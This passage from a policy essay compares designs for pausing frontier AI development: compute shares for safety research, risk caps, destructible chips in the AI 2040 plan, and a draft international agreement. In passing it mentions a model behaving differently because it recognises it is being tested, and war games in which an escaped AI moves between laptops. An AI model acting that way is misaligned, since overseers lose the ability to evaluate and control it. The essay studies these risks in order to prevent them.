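Under the strict version, customers receive nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because most of the value comes later, when compute has grown and the models are much better. Few companies could survive that long without revenue unless a government paid for the chips. The cheapest version is easier to imagine, but it also begins with more than seven months without service and loses about half of the value over the first two years.

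Both promises also depend on early findings still applying to the final models. If half of the knowledge is lost by then, research has to be more productive than Gan's fitted rate for the design to work. Gan holds research compute to its original amount, but people may find better methods during the year, including through safety research. If those methods made research compute twice as effective, the company would have to use 6.25 percent of its chips instead of 12.5 percent to keep to the original speed. An auditor would find it much harder to measure that improvement than to count chips.

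### Should a rule fix the dates or the risk?

A one-year pause, a minimum share of compute for safety, and learn-then-replay all fix the dates in advance. If safety research is less productive than expected, new models arrive on the same schedule and are more dangerous. A cap on monthly risk instead slows development until researchers have learned enough, so less productive research delays new models.

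In Gan's simulations, one risk cap delays development by 12 months at his fitted rate of learning, by 25 months if research is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A country about a year ahead of its rival would have to loosen such a cap to keep its lead, just when research was going badly, and loosening it in a hurry could release everything that had built up.

A monthly cap also allows a large total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The chance is much lower in his simulations of learn-then-replay only because the hazard is far below the cap most of the time. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly, but it would need the same uncertain measurements.

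Rules that fix dates look more dependable when Gan varies his assumptions about how safety research works. Across ten versions of his model, minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the effect of a risk cap ranges from raising it by 24 points to lowering it by 74. A cap can raise the chance because it holds development back late, when the AI models in use are already dangerous.

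A government could combine the two approaches by publishing a schedule for raising the research share and letting assessors halt it if a new model failed its tests. The AI Futures Project's proposal would already have the government adjust the minimum shares according to how capable the models were. The combination would avoid a fixed date on which every restriction ends, and regulators would need only to recognise serious warning signs, not to estimate a monthly risk of 1 percent.

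### Letting chips grow but making them destructible

An international pause could last much longer than an American one, so the AI Futures Project worries more about what would build up during it. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the project's AI 2040 plan begins with a temporary worldwide halt to training new models, while countries declare their chips. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

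Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the next stage, in which the United States and China raise a cap on AI capability together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it for years of alignment research before anyone builds superintelligence, in about 2040.

The plan therefore has no single day on which all restrictions end. There are also reasons not to go too slowly. Agreements between rivals often collapse, as the American-Russian limits on nuclear weapons did. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret effort using the rest might reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Cheaper hardware would also make such efforts easier to hide.

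If the deal collapsed, however, companies could race ahead with the chips they had gained. Under the plan Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. The new American data centres might be built in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war.

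#### Three doubts about the threat

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, doubts that the countries would detect a violation in time. He estimates that an intelligence explosion after years of chip production might take only days. If inspectors needed several days to notice it, the cheater could finish, or copy its models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres.

He also doubts that a country could destroy the chips fast enough, because the cheater might have secretly disabled the switches and could fly in troops to defend the buildings. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop a European violation alone.

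Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages attacks, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheater, because the country would expect to lose its own data centres in return. By then, much of the economy would depend on those data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and industries run by AI. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since the destruction would restore most of the American advantage in compute.

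As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy a large part of the world economy. It would also give AI systems control over weapons, even though the goal is to prevent humans from losing control of AI.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the enormous cost of destroying data centres is partly intentional, because nobody should do it over a trade dispute. He accepts that governments might hold back if a violation looked probably safe. Even then, he argues, the world would have had several more years to study AI than in an unrestricted race. This is a fair argument for preferring the plan to no agreement. It is a weaker answer to the worry about overhang, because a government that misjudged the danger would allow a much faster intelligence explosion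 than it could have faced at the start of the pause.

A critic on LessWrong objected that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes over whether a line of AI research is dangerous. Experts may disagree about this for weeks, whereas radar can show that missiles are on their way. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until they agree to ban a new Chinese technique. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated adding more structure and would accept a better proposal, but that even this arrangement would improve on the present one. The lack of a procedure still matters for the end of the pause, because the two countries would have to agree each time they raised the ceiling.

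### Freezing chips and advancing through software

Davidson's alternative in the Forethought article is to stop building chips and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement then collapsed, companies would have no large stock of unused compute. Building more chips would take time, and governments could respond in the meantime. Developers would also apply new methods as regulators approved them, so fewer unused methods would accumulate.

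This would give up the main safety advantage of more chips, the readable reasoning of very large models. Kokotajlo, who told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of this plan, gives a related example. Suppose researchers find a safe way to build AI that works only with ten times as much compute. Developers can adopt it after a year or two if the stock of chips is growing quickly, but if the stock is frozen, the safer method slows them down tenfold and they will be tempted to avoid it.

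He also expects new kinds of AI to be riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, because the techniques that kept earlier models safe can fail on the new kinds. Better methods could also leak to secret projects.

Davidson argues for freezing chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. If software progress proves too dangerous, governments can allow more chips. If they instead start by allowing more chips and then discover that they can't reliably detect violations, they will have to destroy valuable data centres and factories, which their owners will resist. But Kokotajlo points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Each plan therefore leaves behind something hard to remove, though inspectors can find and count chips.

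A freeze on hardware might also hold for longer than Davidson's argument requires. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one person who had worked on the plan preferred strict limits on compute supply to a ban on better methods. They thought such limits alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

Governments might agree to cap training but not to stop chip production. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought in 2023 that such a cap would still probably be good. The calculations based on Gan's model support his view for a one-year pause if safety research is productive, since the pause then lowers the risk even when catch-up is fast and dangerous. They give much less support to a ten-year cap with no limit on chip production.

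### A halt until safety is shown

The draft agreement Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would restrict both chips and methods. It would cap new training runs at 10^24 operations and further training of existing models at 10^23. Countries would have 120 days to bring their larger groups of chips under monitoring. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run in writing.

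If the research ban worked, few unused methods would accumulate. Chips would still accumulate, but inspectors would know where they were. The people who run the agreement could also change the limits without ending it. If they raised the cap fourfold each year, roughly the historical growth of the largest training runs, it would rise from 10^24 to 10^26 operations in a little over three years. Researchers could study the models at each stage, which they could not do if the cap were removed in a day.

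#### What would count as a reason to resume?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts broadly agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and stop dangerous AI from spreading.
- Countries have set up a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

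World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each one would give them another reason to extend the pause, and some of these problems may never have a solution that everyone accepts.

The alignment requirement has a more basic difficulty, because a long record of success with today's models doesn't show that the same methods will work on much stronger ones, and the agreement forbids anyone to train those. However, the agreement's technical body may authorise exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, including training runs above the cap under its supervision. Researchers could predict how a somewhat larger model would behave, train it in a secure facility and check the predictions before anyone raised the general limit. The results would be useful evidence, though they could be misleading if the model recognised that it was being tested.

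Gan's analysis suggests that they should also measure how productive safety research is. To resume on his terms, a government doesn't need an exact figure, but it must be able to rule out very low values. It also needs evidence that what researchers learn from one model protects the next.

#### Could the pause become permanent?

Under the draft, the governing council could make changes only if the United States and China both agreed. If they disagreed about raising the cap, it would stay where it was, so a pause of this kind would continue by default.

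Fear of a growing jump could also keep the pause in place, as Matthew Barnett warned in the 2023 debate. Whether this happens depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Suppose compute triples each year, which makes a later intelligence explosion about 2.2 times as fast by the AI Futures Project's rule, and suppose the danger of resuming is proportional to that speed. If research removes less than about 6.2 percent of the danger each month, resuming becomes more dangerous over time, and a government that was afraid to resume this year would be more afraid next year. At 3.6 percent a month, for example, the danger grows by about 39 percent a year. At 8.3 percent a month, it falls by about 23 percent a year.

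People who want a pause to last until safety is shown don't regard a long halt as a failure. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for a long one that leaders could later shorten. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98 percent if the leading companies continue as they do now. Someone with that view would much prefer a permanent pause to one that ends too soon. Even the AI 2040 plan would let its pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

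Kokotajlo objects to a complete shutdown mainly because he thinks it probably wouldn't last. He also told 80,000 Hours that if visible projects stop advancing, a secret one may eventually overtake them, but they can stay ahead by advancing slowly. His team has run about 100 war games. In several, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI, usually too late. Three or four games ended with an international group rebuilding AI slowly while one or both countries ran a small secret project and an escaped AI moved between laptops. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of ending the agreement.

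The supporters' reply covers the case in which alignment is still unsolved, but not one in which researchers have learned to develop AI safely at a normal speed and governments keep the pause because they fear a surge. Gan's design could help in that case, since a developer can resume at the original speed however long it has waited. But the permitted research share shrinks as the pause goes on. If compute quadruples every year, the share falls from 12.5 percent after one year to 0.8 percent after three. A company that secretly diverted another 1 percent of its chips to research would then more than double its research compute, so auditors would have to detect much smaller violations after a long pause than after a short one.
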